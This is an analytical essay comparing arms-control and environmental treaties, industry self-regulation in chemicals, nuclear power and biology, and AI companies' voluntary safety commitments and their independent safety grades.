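Fuhrmann and Lupu can match countries only on what researchers can observe, and a government that wants a bomb tries to keep that secret. The gap exaggerates the treaty's effect if the countries outside it wanted a bomb more than they appeared to, and understates it if some countries joined as cover for a secret programme. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculate that these hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their finding. So the treaty very probably helped, though the 83% figure is less certain than the direction of the effect.

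Powerful governments also deserve some of the credit. The United States protected West Germany, Japan and South Korea, which gave them less reason to want their own bombs, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan to give up weapons work. The Soviet Union restrained its allies too. The treaty has no means of enforcement, so it depends on other countries to punish whoever the inspectors catch. A small country therefore has much more to fear than a friend of a permanent member of the Security Council.

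### Biological weapons: a ban that nobody could check

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins of types and in amounts that have no peaceful justification. The convention did not set up an inspectorate. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

Soviet leaders broke the promise almost at once. In the early 1970s they founded Biopreparat, officially a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. Together with military laboratories, it employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox. The Soviet Union had proposed the campaign to eradicate smallpox and donated a great deal of the vaccine. According to Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the country then stockpiled the virus as a weapon for use against a population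 that no longer had immunity.

Outsiders had a strong clue in April 1979, when anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had pushed for the ban on biological weapons, found their account plausible in the 1980s. When he and his colleagues were able to visit in 1992, they mapped where the victims had been on one particular day and found that most had been in a narrow strip directly downwind of the laboratory. By then defectors had described the whole programme, and President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it that year.

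It took 13 years to settle a question that a few inspectors with a right of entry might have settled in weeks. Inspectors might also have reassured the Soviets, since Alibek has said that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. The United States had ended its offensive programme in 1969, three years before the convention, so the treaty required very little of it. The Soviet Union, the country that needed restraining, signed the treaty and continued its offensive programme.

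Governments negotiated over inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheats and would expose commercial secrets and its own biodefence research. The first objection is hard to dismiss, because a tank that grows bacteria for a vaccine can also grow anthrax, a technician can sterilise it before inspectors arrive, and a stockpile can be regrown from a single vial. But even inspectors who missed most laboratories would have had some chance of noticing an enterprise as large as the Soviet Union's Biopreparat.

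### Chemical weapons: declared stocks and hidden ones

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, accepted much closer checks. They declare their weapons and the plants that made them, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) watch the destruction. Inspectors also visit ordinary chemical plants that handle ingredients for weapons. Members may not trade the most dangerous listed chemicals with countries outside the convention. Any member can demand a surprise inspection of any site in another member country, though none ever has.

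By July 2023 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the weapons they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The United States finished last, more than eleven years after the final deadline. This is the largest elimination of a class of weapons that outsiders have verified, but it excludes any weapons that members did not declare. The OPCW, the agency that oversees the treaty, confirmed in 2017 that Russia had destroyed its declared stock. The following year, a Russian nerve agent poisoned a former spy and his daughter in Salisbury, England.

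Syria is the hardest test of the Chemical Weapons Convention. It stayed outside the convention for 16 years and joined in 2013, a few weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and President Obama threatened air strikes. The government declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and an international operation shipped them all out by the following summer. But in April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a year later a chlorine attack killed 43 in Douma.

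Investigators from the UN and the OPCW concluded that the Syrian government was responsible for the sarin attack at Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate. OPCW members, who have no vetoes, voted in 2018 to let the agency name attackers itself, and it later blamed Syria's air force for the attack at Douma. In 2021 the members suspended Syria's voting rights, a trivial penalty for gassing civilians. After Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors in, and the OPCW said that more than 100 sites might need checking, many more than Assad had admitted to.

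This was a partial success, because a government at war gave up 1,300 tonnes of poison it could otherwise have used. The threat of bombing probably achieved more than the convention did, but the convention supplied the inspectors, the procedures and a face-saving way to back down. The convention could do little about a small hidden reserve, or about chlorine, which every country needs for clean water.

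### Ozone: a treaty that worked

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol of 1987 to halve their use of the main CFCs, and within a few years they agreed to phase them out. Every UN member had joined by 2009. Production of the controlled gases has fallen by about 99%. According to a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022, the ozone layer should return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

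The protocol restricted trade with outsiders in both CFCs and products that contained them, such as refrigerators, so the pressure to join grew with the membership. If early members bought 20% of a country's refrigerator exports, it might accept losing those sales by staying out, but once members bought 90%, staying out would be ruinous. Other countries could believe that members would close their markets because doing so, unlike military action, also benefits producers at home.

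A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and replacements could be developed, which helped the Montreal Protocol a great deal. The largest producer, DuPont, opposed controls for years but came to support an international limit in 1986, and in 1988 it promised to stop making the gases. It expected to sell the replacements. Many of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so governments amended the protocol in 2016 to phase them down as well.

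The best evidence that the system can detect cheating comes from CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam. All production should have ended by 2010. Old foam still leaks some, but less each year, so the amount in the air should fall steadily. Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in 2018 that after 2012 it had been falling only about half as fast as before. Emissions must have risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, a quarter above their earlier level, so somebody had to be making the gas again.

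Campaigners from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a private group, then got staff at 18 Chinese companies to admit using CFC-11. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measuring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the increase in emissions, perhaps more, to eastern China. The Chinese government raided factories and tightened its enforcement, and by 2019 global emissions had returned to their level before the rise. Other members did not need to impose trade penalties. But the illegal production went on for about five years before anyone published the evidence, and scientists could locate it only because stations happened to be downwind.

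The ozone treaty's success is unusual even among environmental treaties. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* summarises a commentary by Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater, who find that most such treaties lead to many meetings but little change. Talks on a plastic pollution treaty collapsed for a second time in August 2025.

### Why the results differ

| | Nuclear | Biological | Chemical | Ozone |
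|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choke point | Strong: enriched uranium and plutonium are very hard to make | Almost none: ordinary laboratory equipment is enough | Partial: inspectors can track some ingredients, but chlorine is everywhere | Strong: a few companies made most CFCs |
| Visibility | Good for declared plants, poor for hidden ones | Very poor | Good for declared stocks, poor for small reserves | Very good: the gases show up in the air |
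| Substitutes | An ally's protection, for some countries | Other weapons, for countries that have them | Conventional weapons, for most armies | Replacement gases at a modest cost |
| Enforcement | Sanctions or force by individual countries, with vetoes in the Security Council | A complaint to the Security Council | Loss of votes, or force by individual countries | Trade restrictions and conditional funding |

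The ozone treaty had every advantage in the table and the biological weapons treaty had almost none, so comparing only those two can't show which advantage matters most. The failures in the other cases are more informative, and they show that detection and enforcement both have to work. Iraq's enemies were willing to use force but didn't know about its bomb programme. Everyone knew about North Korea's programme, but nobody was willing to do what ending it required. China's response to the CFC-11 findings suggests that enforcement can be mild when the violators are private companies and their own government wants to stop them.

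Substitutes may be underrated as a way to control dangerous technologies. Giving up CFCs cost most countries little because they could use another gas in their refrigerators. A government that fears invasion has no substitute for a nuclear weapon unless an ally promises to defend it. This is a reason to try to make dangerous technologies less attractive as well as harder to get.

The table also bears on the magnitude argument, because governments have not built their strongest institutions against the largest dangers. A contagious engineered pathogen could kill far more people than sarin, yet the support office of the Biological Weapons Convention has about four staff, while the OPCW has several hundred. Supporters of the magnitude argument can fairly reply that this shows how badly governments have neglected biological threats. But it is also evidence against the hope that a great enough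 danger will by itself lead governments to build a strong institution. They have built strong ones where inspection was practical and complying required little sacrifice.

### The missing comparison

Nobody can know for certain how the last half-century would have gone without these treaties. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that even perfect compliance would not settle how much treaties matter, because countries may comply when a treaty demands little more than they would have done anyway. America's compliance with the biological weapons ban seems to be an example.

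For ozone, scientists can simulate part of what would have happened without a treaty. Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues calculated in 2009 that if production of ozone-destroying gases had kept growing by 3% a year, about two-thirds of the ozone layer would have disappeared by 2065. The chemistry is well established, but the 3% is an assumption about politics. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, nine years before the Montreal Protocol, and other countries might have acted too once satellites showed the hole over Antarctica. The simulation is therefore a good estimate of what would have happened if nobody had acted, but the treaty accounts for an unknown part of the difference between that outcome and the actual one.

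Nuclear treaties are harder to judge, because the disaster they are meant to prevent has not happened. The Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force 56 years ago, and there has been no nuclear war since. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 56 years without one would be 57%. If it were 0.1% a year, the chance would be 95%. Cutting the risk tenfold would be an enormous success, but 56 years without a nuclear war is too short a record to show whether a treaty had done so.

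## Whether self-governance has worked in chemicals, nuclear power and biology

Self-governance is easier to test than treaties against nuclear war, at least in the chemical industry. Thousands of American plants report their pollution every year, and only some of their owners joined a voluntary code, so researchers can compare the two groups. There is less data on nuclear power and biology, but they show more about why people keep to a code.

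### The chemical industry's code

In December 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Canadian chemical companies responded the next year with a code of conduct called Responsible Care. The main American trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, adopted it in 1989. The industry needed to repair its reputation, as the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. Most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful firm could do little to restore trust by itself.

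*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) describes the code's ten principles and more than 100 recommended practices, which every member of the association had to adopt. The code specified what companies should set up but not the results they should achieve. The pollution rules called for "ongoing reduction" of waste without giving an amount, so a firm could comply by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the assessment, and no outsider checked it. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the code, but it had never done so. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The lack of punishment was partly due to antitrust law, which limits how far competitors can go in punishing one another.

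Optimists thought the code could still work because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers, new values would spread, and firms would learn cheaper ways to cut waste. Pessimists expected heavily polluting firms to join, use their membership to deflect criticism, and do very little.

King and Lenox tested these predictions on 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms, using the emissions they reported to the Environmental Protection Agency from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. Then they estimated how much a plant of a given size and type would normally emit. A plant that emitted 130 weighted units when similar plants typically emitted 100 was dirtier than expected, and it counted as improving if the gap shrank.

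The pessimists' predictions were more accurate. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members. Members improved no faster than they had before the code existed, even though the industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period and improved faster after 1990.

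King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. Members might have reported their emissions more fully than other firms, which would make them look dirtier. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant, but that comparison relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study.

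The harder problem, as with treaties, is that members chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* that this could bias the result either way. The code would look less effective than it was if firms joined because they were struggling to cut pollution, and more effective if they joined because they planned to cut it anyway.

The study used plants that became members of the programme for reasons unrelated to their own pollution. For example, if Dow Chemical joined because local officials were pressing it to clean up a plant in New Jersey, its Louisiana plant would become a member too, although nothing had changed in Louisiana. If many such plants then polluted either more or less than similar plants outside the programme, membership would be a plausible cause. The method assumes that Dow doesn't transfer better technology from New Jersey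 to Louisiana, which would also reduce pollution there.

The final estimate covered 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with what it would have emitted outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of decline.

### Fewer accidents, and what outside audits added

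The same two economists reached a much more favourable result on accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%. Matching members with similar non-members gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, or about 15% if the starting rate is the same. Both methods showed a benefit, but its size is very uncertain.

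A company has more reason to prevent an explosion than to reduce a legal, invisible emission, because an explosion destroys its equipment, injures its workers and appears on the news. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that one chemical firm's accident did more harm to other firms after a major crisis in the industry, and that this spillover shrank once the industry had created its new self-regulatory institution. Members therefore gained some protection from each other's accidents, but a company could free ride by enjoying that protection without reducing its own emissions.

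The industry first answered the pollution findings through Terry Yosie, then the vice president in charge of Responsible Care, who said in Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that the programme had been "significantly changed" that year. Responsible Care had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added a compulsory security programme with outside verification. From 2005, every member also needed outside certification. Andrew King came to view the programme more favourably, and wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped it to "achieve its promise".

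Later studies don't show much effect from the certificates. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) followed 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, before and after certification became compulsory, and detected no average effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents in a sample of 1,136 plants. Both studies could have missed a small improvement. But the auditors mainly certify that a company has a management system, and a company can track its emissions very well without reducing them.

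The American Chemistry Council now relies mostly on its members' safety record. Their employee injury rate has fallen by more than 26% since 2017 and reached a record low for the third year running, according to the council's *Responsible Care® Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026). The council calculates that members are three times as safe as the chemical industry overall. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) adds that the most serious category of process accidents fell by 24% over the same period, and that outside auditors have completed more than 2,000 audits since 2004.

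These are real improvements, but they don't show that the code caused them. Members tend to be large companies, which may have been safer to begin with, and the comparison with the rest of the industry doesn't adjust for that. The environmental figures also need care, because the American Chemistry Council's *Cutting Emissions and Conserving Resources* (2025) reports a 14% fall since 2017 in greenhouse gas *intensity*, which usually means emissions per unit of output. If output grew by 20% in that time, total emissions would have risen by about 3%.

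### How nuclear operators police each other

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The accident released little radiation, but it threatened every company that ran a nuclear plant, because the public and Congress might not tolerate another. Joseph Rees's history of what followed, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from this shared risk. People in the industry told Rees that each utility had behaved like an "independent barony" before the accident. In December 1979 the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to set standards above the legal minimum and to inspect one another's plants.

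The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described INPO's inspections when it studied INPO in 2011 as a possible model for oil companies. A team of about 20 people visited each site roughly every two years. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other utilities just for that visit. They spent two weeks studying data, two weeks at the plant, and up to two more on the report. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies, and they avoided checklists so that managers would not treat safety as box-ticking. INPO paid its inspectors industry-level salaries, which helped it avoid the shortage of expertise common in government inspectorates.

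Each site then receives a grade from 1 (the best) to 5. At an annual conference, INPO's president took the chief executives of all the utilities into a private room and revealed every site's grade. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant shutting the plant down, but INPO had not given one since the late 1980s. About 40% of sites got a 1, and INPO congratulated only those sites at the conference dinner. A former chief nuclear officer compared getting a 1 to winning an Academy Award.

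Poor INPO grades cost utilities money as well as embarrassing them, because the utilities' mutual insurer charges better-graded plants less. No utility has tried to leave INPO. One that did would have to prove to the insurer that it had equally good oversight from elsewhere, and would probably lose its cover.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees called the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", also backs up INPO. INPO normally keeps its reports confidential, but it tells the NRC about serious problems at a plant. The most famous case began in December 1984, when INPO's inspectors reported widespread safety failures at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, including staff asleep on the job. The owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little about them. The National Commission recounts that the NRC ordered the plant to shut, an INPO panel condemned the company's plan for reopening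 it, and several top executives lost their jobs.

### What the nuclear record can show

American nuclear plants now run far better than they did in 1979. In its chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, INPO reports that the median plant is available to produce more than 93% of its maximum output, and that radiation doses and industrial accidents are near all-time lows. INPO wrote the chapter itself, but it includes some bad news. Emergency shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two record-low years. INPO also says that the industry's goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures compared with 2021 is "proving to be challenging".

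Nobody can say how much of the long improvement is due to INPO. Every utility joined at about the same time, so researchers have no non-members to compare them with, as they did in chemicals. The NRC also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and electricity markets changed. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that selling plants to independent companies and grouping them under fewer owners was associated with a 10% increase in operating performance, mainly because reactors spent less time out of service. A company that earns money only when its reactor is running has a good reason to maintain it, regardless of inspections.

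The absence of another meltdown is weak evidence for the same reason that the decades without a nuclear war are. About 100 American reactors have run for some 45 years since INPO was founded, which is about 4,500 reactor-years. That record makes a meltdown risk of 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year very unlikely, but we can't use it to tell 1 in 10,000 from 1 in 100,000 with much confidence.

The industry has had at least one serious near miss. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten a large hole almost through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO nor the NRC had caught the problem on earlier visits. The following year INPO started a programme of special reviews for this kind of corrosion.

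Outsiders can't easily judge how good the inspections are, because INPO doesn't publish its grades. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has sometimes criticised INPO for inspecting too gently and questioned its impartiality because the industry funds it. INPO answers that plant staff speak frankly only if they know that what they say will stay private. This is reasonable, and public grades might well make managers hide problems. But without them, the public has to trust the NRC to notice if the inspectors become too lenient.

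INPO also needs new reactor companies to join. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's Jeff Place said that a fair number of these companies take part in its supplier programme but others do not. Start-ups with new designs may feel less tied to the old utilities' reputation, though an accident at one start-up would hurt the rest of the industry.

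### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists had tried a voluntary halt before either industry wrote its code. In the early 1970s they learned to cut DNA from one organism and join it to DNA from another, a technique called **recombinant DNA**. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put genes from a monkey virus into bacteria related to those that live in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in hamsters. When colleagues asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, Berg postponed the experiment.

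In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or genes from animal viruses. As far as anyone knows, scientists around the world complied. The pause lasted until the following February, when scientists meeting at Asilomar in California agreed to resume most of the work with precautions that matched its estimated risk. They agreed to do riskier experiments in sealed laboratories, using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside, and not to do the most dangerous ones at all.

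The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of the country's medical research, turned these ideas into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A university that wanted NIH money for such work had to follow them and set up a committee to review experiments. Congress considered making the guidelines law for everyone, including companies, but never did. Many companies followed them voluntarily.

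The NIH could penalize researchers who broke its funding conditions, and it did. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, treated two patients in Israel and Italy with recombinant DNA without his university's approval. He lost federal grants and resigned as head of his department. Competition also tested the rules. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to clone the rat insulin gene used a piece of carrier DNA before the NIH had certified it. The team destroyed its results and began again with approved carrier DNA.

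Asilomar is good evidence that scientists can pause promising work for a few months, and that a funder can make their rules last. Most of the feared dangers turned out to be slight, and the NIH began to relax the guidelines within a few years, so Asilomar is not evidence that the scientists averted a disaster. The community was also small, most of its members depended on public money, and few of them had yet seen how much money genetic engineering could make.

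A later norm, against creating gene-edited babies, did not hold. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit on gene editing declared that creating them would be irresponsible until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had created gene-edited babies. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and none stopped him. Colleagues condemned him almost unanimously, but it was a Chinese court that sent him to prison for three years.

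### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Laboratories now order much of their DNA online from companies that make it to order. Almost all orders are harmless, but somebody could try to buy the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2006, a *Guardian* journalist showed how few obstacles there were by having a short, harmless piece of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London.

Gene synthesis companies wrote their own rules, and at first they disagreed about how strict to be. In 2009 a group of mostly European firms drafted a code under which a human expert would examine any suspicious order. Two large suppliers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a cheaper method that left the decision to software. They dropped the proposal after criticism, and later that year they and other large firms founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose protocol includes human review. Competition between the two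 codes could easily have led companies to adopt the cheaper one instead.

The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's capacity for making genes. But a person looking for dangerous DNA needs only one careless supplier, and firms outside the consortium can skip screening to save money and deliver sooner. The nonprofit IBBIS in Geneva and others now offer free screening software, which reduces this advantage, though a firm still has to pay an expert to review the orders that the software flags.

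Member companies can fail too. In 2023 a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, with the FBI's knowledge, placed disguised orders for fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Of the 38 suppliers it tried, 36 sent the fragments. The fragments could not infect anyone as delivered, and the sales were legal, but the test exposed a gap that the companies' own compliance reports had not revealed.

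A second test had a better outcome. In October 2025 a team led by Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that, in a test run entirely on computers, common screening programs missed many toxins whose design AI had altered. The team had already told the programs' makers, and several released improvements before the article appeared. The updated programs caught about 97% of the designs most likely to work. The team also left sensitive details out of the article and asked IBBIS to decide who could see them. Specialists found and repaired the fault within months without any new law, but nobody could make every supplier install the repair.

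Governments have mostly encouraged DNA suppliers to screen orders instead of requiring it. Older laws control who may possess or export the most dangerous pathogens, and in some cases their genetic material, but they don't require suppliers to check each order.

| | What existing law controls | Measures on screening |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Possession and transfer of listed pathogens, including DNA that can produce certain viruses | Voluntary guidance since 2010; a 2024 rule for buyers with federal research money, which a 2025 presidential order told officials to replace |
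| United Kingdom | Security of laboratories that hold listed pathogens or certain of their genes | Voluntary guidance since October 2024 |
| European Union | Export of listed pathogens and their genetic material | A proposed Biotech Act from December 2025, with screening duties for suppliers |

Like the NIH guidelines, the American rule of 2024 relied on federal funding. Researchers with federal money would have had to buy from suppliers that screened, which would have given suppliers who wanted their business a reason to comply. In May 2025, just as the rule was due to take full effect, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, a deadline they missed. He also asked for ways to cover purchases made without federal money, which the old rule left out. In early 2026, Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced a bill to make screening compulsory. The European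 proposal goes further than any funding rule can, because it would apply to suppliers whoever their customers are, but it needs the approval of the European Parliament and the member states.

The consortium itself has asked governments for binding rules that apply to everyone, including competitors that don't screen.

### The call not to build mirror life

Many biological molecules come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed sugars. A **mirror bacterium** would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists, including two Nobel laureates, warned in *Science* that such an organism could be extraordinarily dangerous. Immune systems recognise germs partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might not respond to it. The viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria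 in check might not recognise it either. It could spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

Nobody can build a mirror bacterium yet, and the group thought it would take at least another decade. It asked scientists not to try, and funders not to pay for the attempt, unless strong evidence emerged that mirror life would be safe. Some signers had wanted to make mirror life themselves, and Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota gave up her work toward it.

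The call gained support in 2025. Scientists discussed it at conferences in Paris and Manchester, and UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium. The main disagreement is over where research should stop. Mirror-image proteins could make long-lasting drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, and hardly anyone wants to ban them. A mirror ribosome, which assembles proteins, would also help drug makers, but it would be a large step towards a living mirror cell. Some researchers want to rule it out, while others think it is still so far from a dangerous cell that a ban would sacrifice useful medicine.

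Mirror life has so far been an unusually easy case for voluntary restraint. No company sells a product that depends on mirror bacteria, no laboratory is close to making them, and anyone who released them would be at as much risk as everyone else. Restraint will be harder to keep if drug research makes the necessary tools common. A funder's refusal would then matter less to a laboratory with its own money, and He Jiankui's experiment shows that a determined scientist may ignore even a strong consensus.

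### What separates the successes from the failures

| | Membership | Outside checks | Sanctions | Shared reputation | State backing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before 2002 | Larger firms; most others stayed out | None | Expulsion, never used | Strong | Pollution laws, but nobody enforced the code | Probably fewer accidents; no benefit for pollution |
| Responsible Care since 2005 | Much the same | Auditors certify management systems | Expulsion | Strong | Much the same | No detectable effect from certification |
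| INPO | Every US operator | Inspectors from rival utilities; the regulator also inspects | Higher premiums, loss of insurance | Very strong | A regulator that can close plants | Large improvement; INPO's share unknown |
| Recombinant DNA | A small field, then all NIH-funded institutions | Review committees and the NIH | Loss of grants | Strong | Funding conditions | The pause held; a few breaches |
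| DNA screening | Most large suppliers | Occasional tests by researchers | Expulsion | Moderate | Mostly guidance | Disguised orders got through |
| Mirror life | Any scientist who agrees | None | Refusal of funds, disapproval | Moderate | Little so far | Holding, but not yet tested |

Shared reputation helps explain why companies and scientists write codes, but it is less useful for explaining whether those codes work. Bhopal frightened chemical companies about as much as Three Mile Island frightened utilities. But a utility can't hide a meltdown, while few people know how much a chemical plant should emit. King and Lenox observe that a trade association can protect its members by changing what the public believes instead of fixing the problem. Elinor Ostrom's fishermen didn't have that option, because good publicity can't restore a fish stock.

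Judging by Responsible Care's experience since 2005, outside checks are not enough on their own. Their effect also depends on what the outsiders examine and what follows from their findings. INPO's inspectors watch people run a reactor, and a bad grade costs the owner money. Certifying a management system involves less direct observation of the work and smaller financial consequences.

The clearest difference between the stronger and weaker cases is whether somebody can take away something members can't do without. Nuclear utilities need insurance and a licence, and academic biologists need grants, but a chemical company could manage without its trade association and a DNA supplier can sell outside the consortium. This agrees with King and Lenox's suggestion that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". Andrew King's later summary for Tuck also lists pressure from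 campaigners or the threat of regulation among the features of effective programmes. Those who can withhold what members need don't have to be officials, but in both of the stronger cases the state was one of them.

The National Commission similarly concluded from failures in other industries that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but cannot replace it. For example, American power companies avoided Environmental Protection Agency rules on coal ash by adopting a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam in Tennessee gave way and released more than a billion gallons of ash.

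Six cases are too few to settle how much each factor matters, especially as the nuclear industry had nearly all of the factors. It also had an advantage that the table leaves out. In 1979 most American utilities were regional monopolies with state-regulated prices, so they could share safety lessons without helping a competitor and pass much of the cost to customers. Oil companies drill in many places with different equipment and guard their methods, and the commission expected them to find it harder to let rivals inspect their rigs. It still urged them to create a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, which lobbies for the industry, but in 2011 the companies set up the Center for Offshore Safety inside that organization.

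## Whether AI companies have kept their own safety commitments

A bad grade from the nuclear operators' institute raises a reactor owner's insurance premiums. Nobody has similar leverage over AI companies, which have governed themselves mostly through written promises. Researchers have scored some of those promises, and events in 2026 tested others.

### What companies promised in 2023

President Biden's administration collected the first large set of safety commitments from AI companies. In May 2023, Biden and his vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). In July, those four companies made eight voluntary commitments together with Amazon, Meta and Inflection. Eight more companies signed in September, and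 Apple in July 2024.

The companies promised to attack their own models to find dangers, a practice called **red-teaming**, with help from outside experts. They also promised to share information about risks, reward outsiders who report flaws, and guard their models' **weights**, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model. The other commitments covered labels for AI-made sound and images, public reports on what models can do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as cancer and climate change. All eight commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues. The White House set up no way to check whether the companies kept them.

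In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insiders who might steal its model weights. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 companies had itself published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

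The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%), and Apple scored lowest with 13%. Companies did worst on securing model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of them scored zero. (The paper's text gives Palantir zero here, but its table gives Palantir full marks, which would raise the average to 23%.) Companies also did badly on rewards for reporting flaws, averaging 34%, which is surprising because these rewards only work if companies advertise them.

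A low score doesn't prove that a company broke its word. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, and they have good reason to keep details of their security from potential thieves. High scores can also mislead. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so they automatically got all four points for labelling, which added 13 percentage points to their totals. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents child exploitation from being detected.

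The promises were also narrower than they looked. The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it would never have covered a model from a company that stayed behind the leaders. For the companies that signed in September, the White House changed the threshold to models more powerful than the company's own best.

It is harder to know whether the promises changed anything. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, but they would have done that anyway to attract customers. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, while the other ten companies averaged 41%. The association's technical advice may have helped, but its members build the most advanced models and may have done more of this work anyway. In the chemical industry, dirtier firms tended to join the voluntary code. Here the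 companies with better records joined, so their higher scores don't show that the association helped.

### Grades for safety in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct and has a broader scope, grading how safely companies behave regardless of what they promised. Seven outside experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public material and a survey of the companies. Each expert gave letter grades in six areas, and the institute averaged them.

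| Company | Score on the 2023 commitments | Index grade, December 2025 | Index grade, July 2026 | Answered the survey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | C+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 83% | C+ | C | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C | Yes |
| Meta | 67% | D | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D | D- | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | D | F | No |
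| DeepSeek | Did not sign | D | F | No |
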